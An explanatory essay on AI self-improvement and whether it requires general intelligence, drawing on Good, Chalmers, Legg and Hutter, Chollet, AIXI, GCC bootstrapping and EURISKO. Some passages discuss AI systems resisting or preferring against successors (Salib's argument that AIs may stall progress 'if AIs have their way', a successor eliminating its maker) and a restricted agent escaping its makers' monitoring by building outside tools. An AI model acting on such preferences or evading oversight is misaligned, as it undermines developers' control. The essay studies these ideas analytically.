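# Self-improvement in AI systems as a route to new capabilities, and whether it requires general intelligence

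## What self-improvement and general intelligence mean, and four claims that link them

Self-improvement is when an AI system raises its performance by changing, or helping to change, its own code, weights, tools or successor. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training sets. General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, including the ability to learn tasks the system was not built for. A narrow system performs well in only one domain, such as a board game or code optimisation.

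Writers on AI have tied self-improvement to general intelligence since the field began. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that researchers should program a child's mind and educate it, which he thought would be easier than programming an adult's. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. A year later Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, reversed the order, predicting that programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement" would come first and intelligence would follow. Yampolskiy (2015) quotes all three in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* and remarks that software of the strongest self-improving kind did not yet exist. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, still held that no such systems existed, but added that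 they "could arrive before most institutions are prepared", as Der Spiegel (2026) reported.

Good and Minsky cannot both have described the only route. Whether either did depends a good deal on what the words mean.

### What a system can change

People use "self-improvement" for anything from a chatbot that thinks longer about a sum to a model that helps design the chips it will run on. It helps to sort these cases by what is being changed.

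| What changes | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | The model samples many solutions and returns the most common one | Nothing |
| Memory and prompts | The system saves notes and reads them before its next task | The notes, beside an unchanged model |
| The scaffold | An agent rewrites the code that decides when it runs a test or a search | New code around an unchanged model |
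| The weights | The system trains on its own best games or answers | A different network |
| The training code | A search program finds a better network design or learning rule | A better recipe, which pays off at the next training run |
| A successor | One model writes or filters the training data for the next | A separate system |
| The hardware | A model improves a chip design | Better chips, once a factory has made them |

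The scaffold is the ordinary code, prompts and tools around a trained model that turn it into an agent.

The first row falls outside the definition above because the system is unchanged afterwards. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "test-time scaling" for extra computation that typically leaves no lasting change, and "test-time learning" for methods that update memory, prompts or weights while the system is in use. The survey also notes that the two can overlap, since a system can learn from answers it found by searching longer. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, worked this way. Its search found better moves than its network would have picked alone, training pushed the network towards those moves, and the better network then made the next search stronger. Its code stayed the same throughout. *From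 AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero as its example of improvement through data, which it distinguishes from improvement through code and designs and from improvement through a division of labour among many agents.

Yampolskiy raises the concern that a system that keeps rewriting itself may end up with almost none of its original code, so its successor may not be the same "self". This doesn't matter for the definition Genewein and colleagues use, because by "self" they mean only that the process feeds back into itself. The definition used here follows theirs and counts successors, but it excludes changes that don't improve the system. For example, a computer virus that scrambles its own code to escape detection modifies itself without getting better at anything. Yampolskiy puts this kind of change in his lowest category, below weak and strong self-improvement.

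A second, more important distinction is between getting better at a task and getting better at improving. Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which each gain makes the system better at producing the next one. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, is a human example of the difference. He built tools partly to help him build better tools, and they did improve his work. But in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that Engelbart's inventions never sped up his engineering enough to sustain further inventions.

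Yampolskiy seems to draw this line too strictly. He excludes a system that only acquires more memory or processors, because it has not become better at improving itself, but he would include one that engineers a faster kind of memory. Yet a program that searches for improvements by running experiments will run twice as many on twice the chips. If the system's own work brought in those chips, each gain helps produce the next. This loop differs from one that works by producing better ideas, and it is slower where it depends on factories. Forecasters therefore use a separate term, "software intelligence explosion", for AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers held fixed.

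Finally, a new capability is different from a cheaper way of doing something old. A capability here is a kind of task that a system can complete reliably at a practicable cost. Making a program 20% faster normally adds no capability, but a very large saving can. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year, so that a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. At some point an ordinary laboratory could afford the job, even if nobody had discovered a new method for it. An improvement therefore counts as a gain in efficiency, rather than a new capability, if the old system could have done the task at a price somebody would sensibly have paid.

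### Two measures of general intelligence, and a checklist

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turn this into a single number. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's score is

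$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule that turns the history so far into a choice of next action;
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that turns the same history into the next observation and reward (a chess game counts as one, and so does a guessing game with two coins);
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1;
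- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$;
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the sum;
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the result, the universal intelligence of the agent.

Because there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter therefore halve the weight for each extra bit needed to describe an environment, so one that takes ten more bits counts for about a thousandth as much. They justify this by Occam's razor, arguing that an intelligent agent prefers the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen, and that a test weighted towards simple environments will on average reward this preference.

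The measure gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would earn a high reward in one fairly complicated environment and very little anywhere else, so its total is tiny. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought after each observation, picks the best entry nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. The ranking is correct by their definition, but it is a reason to be careful with the phrase "more general", since the crude learner is more general than Deep Blue and would be useless for improving software.

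No computer can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, concede that one may object to averaging over all computable worlds when the systems have to work in this one. They keep the score as a guide to what "more general" would mean in the limit and do not try to compute it.

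In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet disagrees fundamentally, arguing that skill is a product of intelligence and that measuring skill therefore doesn't measure intelligence. A developer can produce skill at any task known in advance, either by building in the knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, adjusted for what it knew at the start, how much practice it got, and how far the test differs from the practice. To measure that difference, he takes the shortest program that succeeds on the test and calculates what share of it one would still have to write if one already had the shortest program that performed perfectly in practice. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and spend the same number of hours practicing tasks that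 neither knew beforehand, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

Chollet also denies that intelligence has an absolute scale. People can find a near-shortest route through a small set of points about as well as good algorithms do, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest route. In Chollet's view, human intelligence looks universal because humans write the tests. He treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, always relative to a range of tasks, which for practical purposes should be the human range. Any actual test, however, may cover only a small part of that range. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this criticism of ARC-AGI, the set of abstract puzzles that grew out of Chollet's proposal, arguing that a high score may show little more than an aptitude for that class of puzzle.

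The most useful part of Chollet's account for self-improvement is his distinction between an intelligent system and the "skill program" it produces. In his terms, a training algorithm is an intelligent system, and the frozen network it produces, which no longer learns, is a skill program. A change that makes the frozen network play better chess raises skill, but only a change to how the network learns can raise intelligence. AlphaZero's weights improved enormously over its practice games without any change in how efficiently it learned from each practice game. This distinction is close to the earlier one between getting better at a task and getting better at getting better, but it isn't the same, because AlphaZero's gains did contribute to its later gains for a while, within each game it was trained on.

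Most discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use neither measure and instead compare machines with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper weights equally ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and hearing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

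Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "recursive AI", which they define as AI that can run the entire cycle of AI research and development without human input and so create markedly more advanced systems. They list it among several types of AI that can arrive before or after AGI. Recursive AI is the extreme case of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, with or without people involved.

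That settles less than it may appear to. A tenth of the AGI score is for hearing, including a sense of rhythm and musical judgement, and a system that cannot hear could presumably still do AI research. So a self-improving system could easily fall short of AGI on this definition. The harder question is whether the research cycle needs the abilities that look more central. Hendrycks and colleagues say that present substitutes for long-term memory break down on tasks that take days or weeks of accumulated context, as much AI research does. Their definitions therefore allow Recursive AI to come before AGI, but their account of what current systems lack gives some reason to expect that it would need at least one of the missing abilities.

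### Four claims

Much of the argument about self-improvement and general intelligence slides between four different claims.

1. General intelligence is enough for self-improvement (the sufficiency claim).
2. General intelligence is required for self-improvement (the necessity claim).
3. Self-improvement produces general intelligence (the production claim).
4. The two can vary independently, so that a system may have either without the other (the independence claim).

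Good's argument is a version of the sufficiency claim, and Minsky's forecast is a version of the production claim. The production claim is also the basis for the idea of a "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for a system designed to reach general intelligence mainly by improving itself.

A general intelligence that cannot improve itself would refute the sufficiency claim. Human beings may be an example. Yampolskiy observes that people have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but have not understood how it gives rise to their intelligence, let alone rewritten it. Even if this example refutes the sufficiency claim, the necessity claim could still be true, because general intelligence might be one of several things that self-improvement requires.

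The necessity claim is false if even one narrow system improves itself. Opinions have varied widely on how capable a system must be to start improving itself. Yampolskiy guesses that it must be at roughly human level, though he does not rule out a lower minimum, and he mentions others who think even human ability would be too little. John von Neumann similarly thought that machines that build machines degenerate below a critical level of complexity and can become explosive above it, but a complex system need not be general. Finding a narrow system that improves itself would not refute the sufficiency claim, since every general system might still be able to do the same. It would strengthen the production claim, because if only general systems could improve themselves, self-improvement could make a general system more general but could never make a narrow system general.

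A self-improving system that stayed narrow however long it ran would refute the production claim in the form "self-improvement always leads to general intelligence", but not the weaker form, that it sometimes does. It would not count against the sufficiency claim or the necessity claim.

The independence claim is true exactly when the sufficiency and necessity claims are both false. A narrow self-improver refutes only the necessity claim, so people who cite one as proof that the two properties are unrelated are claiming too much. Refuting the independence claim shows that general intelligence is either sufficient for self-improvement or necessary for it, but not which. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested one way a machine could have one property without the other, which Yampolskiy reports as the "correlation obstacle". Perhaps none of the properties that people would like to amplify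 in a machine correlates with the ability to design better software.

Each claim is also ambiguous, because "self-improvement" may mean the plain or the recursive kind. A counterexample to one reading can be irrelevant to the other, as an ordinary piece of software shows.

### A compiler that compiles itself

Every self-improving process needs a proposer that suggests changes, an evaluator that decides whether each change is an improvement, and a way to store the changes it keeps, in a file or in a set of weights. The evaluator may rely on a proof, a score, a game result or a judgement. The process is recursive only if the changed system does the next round of proposing or evaluating, and does it better. The system may also improve on tasks other than those on which people trained or selected it, which is called transfer.

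A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. An optimising compiler is designed to produce a translation that runs fast. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile itself, and GCC, a widely used free compiler, routinely does so in three stages.

First, the compiler already on the machine translates GCC's source code into a working GCC, which may run slowly because an older or cruder compiler translated it. This first GCC then translates the same source code into a second GCC, which can be faster because it was compiled with GCC's own optimisations. Finally, the second GCC translates the source code again to make a third. The installation manual, in the copy hosted by TU Dortmund, recommends the full procedure partly because the resulting compiler "could also have better performance".

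The third is no faster than the second. According to the *Makefile Targets* page of GCC's manual, the last two stages should in theory give the same results, and users can run a command to check that they do. If the results differ, the manual's advice is to suspect that the second compiler has translated GCC incorrectly, and to report a potentially serious bug. Without the comparison, the third stage is useless, according to a 2015 reply on the project's help list in the thread *Is configure (with bootstrap) same as configuring in three build directories*.

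The gains stop because the first and second compilers, though they run at different speeds, come from the same source code. They therefore follow the same rules and produce the same output from the same input. Each compiles GCC's source code to make the next compiler, so the second and third are identical, and a fourth would be too.

Yampolskiy describes a program that optimises source code and is then run on its own code. It may gain from more than one pass, but like GCC it eventually stops improving. As an illustration, he imagines a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, falling to nothing after a few more. A second gain is possible if each pass starts from the output of the previous one, which may still have room for improvement, whereas GCC starts from the original source every time.

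Of the parts listed above, the proposer is the set of optimisation rules that programmers wrote into the source code. There is hardly an evaluator, because the rules use built-in estimates of what will run faster and the final comparison checks for errors, not speed. The new compiler replaces the old one, so the change persists, and the new compiler does the next round of work. But its proposals are no better, because it gained only speed, and finding a better optimisation takes a better rule. More speed would help only if the rules included a search with a time limit, since a faster compiler could then search further in the time allowed.

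The compiler has no general intelligence on any of the definitions above. It learns nothing, so it has no intelligence on Chollet's measure, and it would score close to the bottom on Legg and Hutter's. But it does improve itself, which refutes the necessity claim for plain self-improvement. The example doesn't settle the claim for recursive self-improvement, because the improved compiler can be applied to itself again but then stops improving. The compiler also gains no new capability, since it only translates the same programs faster.

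Compilers have improved a great deal because people keep editing their source code. *Compiler Quest*, a tutorial that builds a compiler from almost nothing, compares the work to a role-playing game. The programmer adds a feature, compiles the result with the previous version, and finds the next feature easier to write. The loop continues as long as the programmer has ideas. The code that runs large AI models is also compiled, and *safe recursive self improvement with verified compilers* argues that better compilers would let companies do the same work with less hardware. The compiler is a narrow system that translates code, and a general intelligence, so far usually a human, supplies its new rules.

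## Does general intelligence bring the ability to self-improve?

If GCC needs programmers to supply its new rules, it seems that a machine with all of their abilities could do that work and continue without them. I. J. Good made the classic case for this in 1965, and most later arguments that general intelligence is enough for self-improvement are versions of his.

### Good's inference

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He needed only one more sentence to get from there to an "intelligence explosion". Written out in full, the steps are:

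1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is one of the machines that people can design.
5. So it can design a machine better than itself.
6. The new machine is in the same position, and so is the one after that.

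Good did not spell out steps 4 and 5, which Chalmers (2010) supplied in *The Singularity*. They are necessary because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself.

Good's argument also assumes that a machine that outdoes any single person can outdo a team. Teams design modern computers, and a machine could be a better engineer than every member of a large team and still achieve less than the team. Good could reasonably answer that people would run many copies of the machine, but that adds a premise about cost.

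Good also assumed that the machine would have access to what it needed to improve itself. To rewrite itself, a machine must be able to read and change its own code. A machine that builds a successor doesn't need access to its own code, but it does need roughly what its builders had: knowledge of how such machines work, computers, and time to experiment.

There must also be improvements left to find. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe. A program can learn the perfect strategy by playing against itself, and after that more speed can't make it a better player. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but working it out is far beyond any practical computer, so players can keep getting closer to it. The real world is presumably more like chess. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit of what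 minds can do.

Finally, each new machine must be able to repeat the step, and being better than the last machine doesn't guarantee that it can. In a reply to commentators on *The Singularity*, Chalmers recounts how a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley made this point by applying Good's argument to schools. Suppose people train a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggests the argument may fail because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because the pupils' brains may limit how good they can become. Designing machines may be different, but Good's argument gives no reason to think so. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the return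 on reinvested intelligence as the key issue in Good's thesis.

Good's inference uses only one of the intellectual activities his definition covers, which is designing machines. Steps 3 to 6 would apply equally well to a machine that surpassed people at designing machines but could not follow a conversation. In Good's argument, broad ability is therefore sufficient for self-improvement because it includes machine design, but the argument does not show that broad ability is necessary.

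People often assume that general intelligence brings the ability to self-improve. Vinding reports in *When Machines Improve Machines* that many expect an intelligence explosion to come from AGI, but Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whom he quotes, require only a better-than-human capacity to design AI. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an AGI that upgrades itself, but its threshold for an explosion is a critical level of "self-improvement capability", not of generality. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) goes furthest, arguing that the only abilities necessary and sufficient for an intelligence explosion are those concerned with raising intelligence itself.

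General intelligence in the usual sense does not guarantee the ability to self-improve. Good's machine is good at machine design because he defined it that way, but a machine as versatile as an average adult might be no better at AI research than an average adult is. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He had the order wrong, since AI systems became useful programmers early, but he was right that a general system need not be good at the work self-improvement requires.

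### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument in three stages. He writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one that outdoes the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one whose lead over that person is comparable to the person's lead over a mouse. His premises are:

- **Equivalence:** people will build AI within centuries.
- **Extension:** once there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
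- **Amplification:** once there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.

Each premise comes with the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to create them.

Only the amplification premise depends on self-improvement. For the equivalence premise, Chalmers argues that people could eventually copy the workings of a brain, or reproduce what evolution achieved without foresight. For the extension premise, he argues that whatever method produces AI will probably be one that people can improve, or will help them find one. If they built AI with a learning algorithm, for instance, they could probably refine the algorithm. Some methods of making a general intelligence can't be improved in this way. Chalmers's example is sexual reproduction, which creates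 general intelligences but doesn't create more intelligent ones when people get better at sex.

The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, if one system is more intelligent than another by some ratio, the best system it can design exceeds the other's best design by at least the same ratio. Without the thesis, the gains may shrink with each generation until progress nearly stops. If a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point, however many generations follow. Chalmers finds the thesis plausible but has no proof of it, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on it.

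### The argument without intelligence

Chalmers then shows that the argument needs only a self-amplifying capacity $G$, rather than a single property called intelligence. A capacity is self-amplifying if systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. For the result to be interesting, some other capacity $H$ that people care about must also rise when $G$ rises far enough. He gives programming ability as an example of $G$ and some specific kind of reasoning as an example of $H$.

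The formal version is short. Write $G(x)$ for how much of the capacity system $x$ has, and $G'(x)$ for the most that any system created by $x$ could have. Let $x_0$ be the human race. Chalmers assumes that people can create something better than themselves, so that $G'(x_0) > G(x_0)$. He also assumes that for any two systems $a$ and $b$ in the chain, with $a$ ahead of $b$,

$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \geq \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

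This is the proportionality thesis again, for one capacity. Now suppose that people create a system $x_1$ that beats them by a factor $\delta > 1$. Then

$$G'(x_1) \geq \delta \, G'(x_0) \geq \delta \, G(x_1)$$

The first inequality is the assumption about ratios. The second holds because people did create $x_1$, so the best they can create is at least as good as $x_1$. It follows that $x_1$ can create a system $x_2$ that beats it by the same factor, and after $n$ generations

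$$G(x_n) \geq \delta^n \, G(x_0)$$

If each generation is 10% better than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. If $H$ grows more slowly than $G$, so that a hundredfold gain in $H$ requires a thousandfold gain in $G$, 73 generations are enough.

The derivation does not use $H$. If programming ability amplifies itself, it will grow even if no other ability does, so recursive self-improvement requires only one capacity, while general intelligence requires many. Whether recursive self-improvement brings general intelligence depends on how the capacities are correlated. The proof leaves this empirical question open, which gives rise to the correlation obstacle.

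Chalmers weakens the connection further in two ways. He allows that $G$ may be correlated only with the ability to *create* systems that have $H$. A program that was superb at design and poor at everything else could then produce a general intelligence without being one. He also notes that the chain could in principle start from a system well below human level, as long as it could improve itself or design something better. But he considers people the clearest case of a system able to start such a chain, and does not find it obvious that any less intelligent system could.

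That doubt matters because capacities that are separate in theory may be hard to separate in practice. Hall reports Lou Steinberg's explanation for why the attempt to automate programming had faded by the mid-1980s. Steinberg argued that a description of a program is useful only if it is much simpler than the program, and that understanding such a description takes arbitrary knowledge of the world. If Steinberg is right, a program could not become a very good programmer if it knew only about code. Chalmers's restatement shows that the necessity claim doesn't follow from the idea of self-improvement, but the claim could still be true.

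Hutter writes in his commentary that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a definition of intelligence. He mostly agrees with the argument but thinks it leaves out what an explosion would consist of. For example, if a simulated world and everyone in it sped up together, the inhabitants would notice no change, while outside observers would soon be unable to follow events and might see only noise, so it is not clear that anyone would have observed an increase in intelligence. This is a fair objection to the word "explosion", but it weakens the restatement less, because one can measure whether programs are getting better at writing programs without a theory of intelligence. A definition is needed only to judge whether the result is generally intelligent.

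### Building an equal

Good and Chalmers both begin with a machine that is better than its makers. Hall asks what follows if people can build only their equal. That machine could also build its own equal, since it could do whatever people can do. But it doesn't follow that people or the machine could build anything better, and a chain of equals could go on forever without any improvement.

Hall uses "universality" for the level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and he takes seriously the possibility that people fall just short of it. Animals can learn a good deal without coming anywhere near it. Chimpanzees, he writes, "will never create even a chimp-level AI". He treats speed as a separate question. He estimates that ten years of progress in chips would let a human-level program run a thousand times faster, so that it could write a book in two or three hours.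 The extra speed would let it do far more work, but would not enable it to learn anything that a person with enough time could not.

Hall ultimately favours universality because of what people can do together. An individual has a limited memory, grows set in their ways and dies. The scientific community has none of these limits, and he sees no upper bound on what it can learn. So if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that works like the scientific community. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement will require many machines, each at the level of a research scientist. He puts that level at an IQ of about 140, though he admits that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate.

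The argument is good evidence that a community can keep improving its methods for centuries. It is weaker evidence that there is no limit, because a few centuries of progress cannot show that progress will never stop, and the number of scientists grew enormously over the same period. It also suggests a way to repair the gap in Good's inference, which is to require that machines outperform the whole community of human researchers, since a machine that is better than each member may not be enough.

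### Human beings

People are the most familiar candidates for general intelligence without self-improvement. Walsh (2016) uses them in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* to argue that the ability to do a task is different from the ability to get better at it. People find it much easier to learn a particular task than to get better at learning in general. Average IQ has risen only slowly over the last century, and raising one's own is about as hard as it ever was.

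Walsh thought that the same was true of machines. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself, because people had worked out the improvements to the algorithms. That was a fair description of 2016, but the example favours Walsh, because recognising speech is not much use for AI research. Programming is, so a model that learns to program well could help to build its successor. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replies to Walsh with Chalmers's proof, noting that it assumes the proportionality thesis. Walsh more or less denies that thesis, so the proof does little to answer him.

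People cannot rewrite their brains, but they have built tools that get around this limit. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* gives the example of the calculator, which people built to do arithmetic differently because they could not change how their brains did it. A change to an AI system's tools counts as self-improvement if it raises performance, and by the same standard a person who builds a calculator has improved herself. People are therefore a counterexample only to the claim that a general intelligence can redesign the part of itself that does the thinking, not to the weaker claim that general intelligence is enough for self-improvement in this broader sense.

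### AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. It gets the highest possible score on the measure of universal intelligence that he later defined with Shane Legg. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing an action:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

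where

- $k$ is the present step and $m$ is the last one;
- $a$, $o$ and $r$ are the action, observation and reward at each step;
- $q$ is a program that might describe the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits;
- $U$ is a universal computer that runs $q$ on the agent's actions.

For each possible future, AIXI considers every program that fits both that future and what it has seen so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It multiplies the programs' total weight by the reward in that future, adds up the results over all possible futures, and picks the action with the highest total.

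AIXI cannot improve itself because nothing scores higher on the measure. A second reason is that it is not part of the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing actions. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who can affect the game only by pressing buttons. The row of maximum signs in AIXI's formula also means that it computes the value of each action on the assumption that it will choose perfectly at every later step, so a change that improved its later choices would add nothing to that value.

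AIXI is the most general agent possible and it never improves, so taken literally it refutes the claim that general intelligence is sufficient for self-improvement. But no computer can run AIXI, so it is weak evidence about systems that people could build. Hutter himself thinks that agents that fall short of AIXI would probably improve themselves, because doing so would bring them more reward. Such an agent would have room to get better, and as a physical thing it would have parts to change, which Demski and Garrabrant say is why an agent inside its environment can self-improve at all.

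Researchers have not yet worked out a good theory of what such an agent would do. AIXI, the most developed mathematical account of general intelligence, explains almost nothing about self-improvement. It considers only environments that are, in a precise sense, easier to compute than AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that this excludes any environment containing a second AIXI, so the usual proofs that AIXI performs well no longer apply. A successor of AIXI's own kind would cause the same problem. A variant called reflective AIXI avoids it by using an imaginary device that lets agents reason about others as powerful as themselves. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this variant, but it still assumes unlimited computing power, and they say that how it treats recursive self-improvement is an open question.

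### An AI that its makers keep from improving itself

The known-algorithm non-self-improving agent is a type of AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed partly for safety. Its makers would build a powerful system from algorithms that people understand, run it on a very large computer cluster, and not let it modify itself extensively. Arbital's example is a system that could solve protein folding and build nanotechnology while people monitored its processes. The makers would give up the gains from self-improvement, and a less cautious group might overtake them.

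Good intentions would not be enough to keep a general system from improving itself. Even if it could not change its own code, it might still build something outside itself that did part of its thinking better, as in Arbital's calculator example. Its makers would then have to watch it constantly, and Arbital warns that they might miss some cases.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that there is no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design in general. The commenter argues that people already use powerful software to build AI, and that this software will keep improving until human help adds nothing. A reply in the same thread concedes that one could describe an ordinary neural network as improving itself while it trains, but adds that training doesn't change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding it. So "non-self-improving" here means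 "not improving in ways that its makers cannot follow". Such a system could still adjust its weights, which would count as self-improvement in the broad sense.

### Access, permission and ability

Defenders of the sufficiency claim can reply that none of these cases shows a lack of ability. People lack access to the workings of their brains, AIXI is modeled as separate from its environment, and the restricted agent lacks permission. Chalmers includes this reply in his argument, where a "defeater" is anything that stops a system from using its capacity.

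The reply works for the agent restricted by design, which might improve itself if its makers let it. It doesn't work for AIXI, which would have nothing to improve even with full access to itself. It is only partly right for people, because Yampolskiy says they lack an understanding of their DNA, and that is a gap in ability.

The claim also becomes impossible to refute if every failure to self-improve counts as a lack of access. Chalmers admits that it can be unclear whether circumstances prevent a system from using a capacity or mean that it never had one, and he gives limited resources as an example. A fair test would give the system its code, the means to change it and a reasonable amount of computing power, and then see whether it improved itself.

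A system might pass that test and still choose not to improve itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable AI that people have. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a stronger one with the same goal. If each is rewarded only for the clips it makes itself, the stronger one gains by getting rid of its maker. Salib argues that an AI's choice will depend on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to see this danger, and to ensure that an improved version shares its goals. Roughly human-level intelligence seems to be enough to see the danger, but people still find it hard to ensure that an AI shares their goals. He therefore predicts that progress will stall for a time at around that level, "at least if AIs have their way".

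AI systems that don't want successors may not be able to prevent them, since developers decide what to train and can use a model's help without asking whether it wants a successor. Chalmers notes that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating better successors might be enough for an intelligence explosion, if it came first. Still, he and Hutter both think unwillingness is the most likely obstacle to one. If they are right, a general system's failure to self-improve would not by itself show that it was unable to.

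Software can get access to its own workings much more easily than people can. A program can read its own source code, copy itself, change the copy and run both versions side by side, which no person can do with a brain. But a system can read its code without understanding it, and a neural network's weights reveal little about how the network works. Even with access and permission, a system still needs a way to find a change that works.

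## How a program finds changes to its own code

The changes a proposer can suggest depend on what it reads and what it may alter. If it reads only the program's source code, it has to guess what is wrong, whereas a record of failed tasks gives it some evidence. If it may alter only one numerical setting, it can try every value. A proposer that may alter any line of code could in principle turn the program into any other program, but it has far too many possible changes to try them all.

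Random edits almost never improve a program. A program of 1,000 characters, written with 100 different symbols, has 99,000 possible one-character edits and nearly five billion two-character ones. Most of these break the program or change nothing that matters, and a useful new feature usually takes many lines that only work together. *EURISKO*, Douglas Lenat's 1983 paper on the program of that name, describes large programs as thousands of pieces in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", where a random change is likely to produce an error.

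Lenat saw the same thing when he used EURISKO to simulate evolution. Random mutation hardly improved the animals, but they improved quickly once the program had learned which changes belong together. For instance, it learned that an animal that gets worse at fighting should also get better at sensing predators. One animal acquired thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. A proposer therefore needs some knowledge of which changes are likely to work, and that knowledge might be narrow or broad.

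### EURISKO

Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976, after his previous program, AM, had stopped producing new ideas. AM invented mathematical concepts and looked for patterns in them, guided by 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces how it got from sets to prime numbers and then to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown write that AM was apparently limited by its inability to write new heuristics for the fields it reached. They recall that treating heuristics as one more field for the program to explore seemed a straightforward remedy.

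EURISKO stored everything it knew, including its heuristics, in the same format. Each concept was a record with named entries, which Lenat called slots. The record for an energy gun in a war game, for example, had slots for what kind of weapon it was, how rare it was, and how useful it had proved, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The record for a heuristic had slots for when the rule applied and what it did. Because heuristics were records too, one heuristic could edit another.

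In one case, a heuristic recommended generalising anything that had worked many times, and EURISKO applied it to a successful rule called H12. Another heuristic generalised H12 by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new rule came up as possibly relevant much more often than H12 but was actually relevant no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake and tracked how each performed. One that survived prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. This heuristic changed the part of EURISKO that proposed changes, and it ruled out a class of bad proposals from then on.

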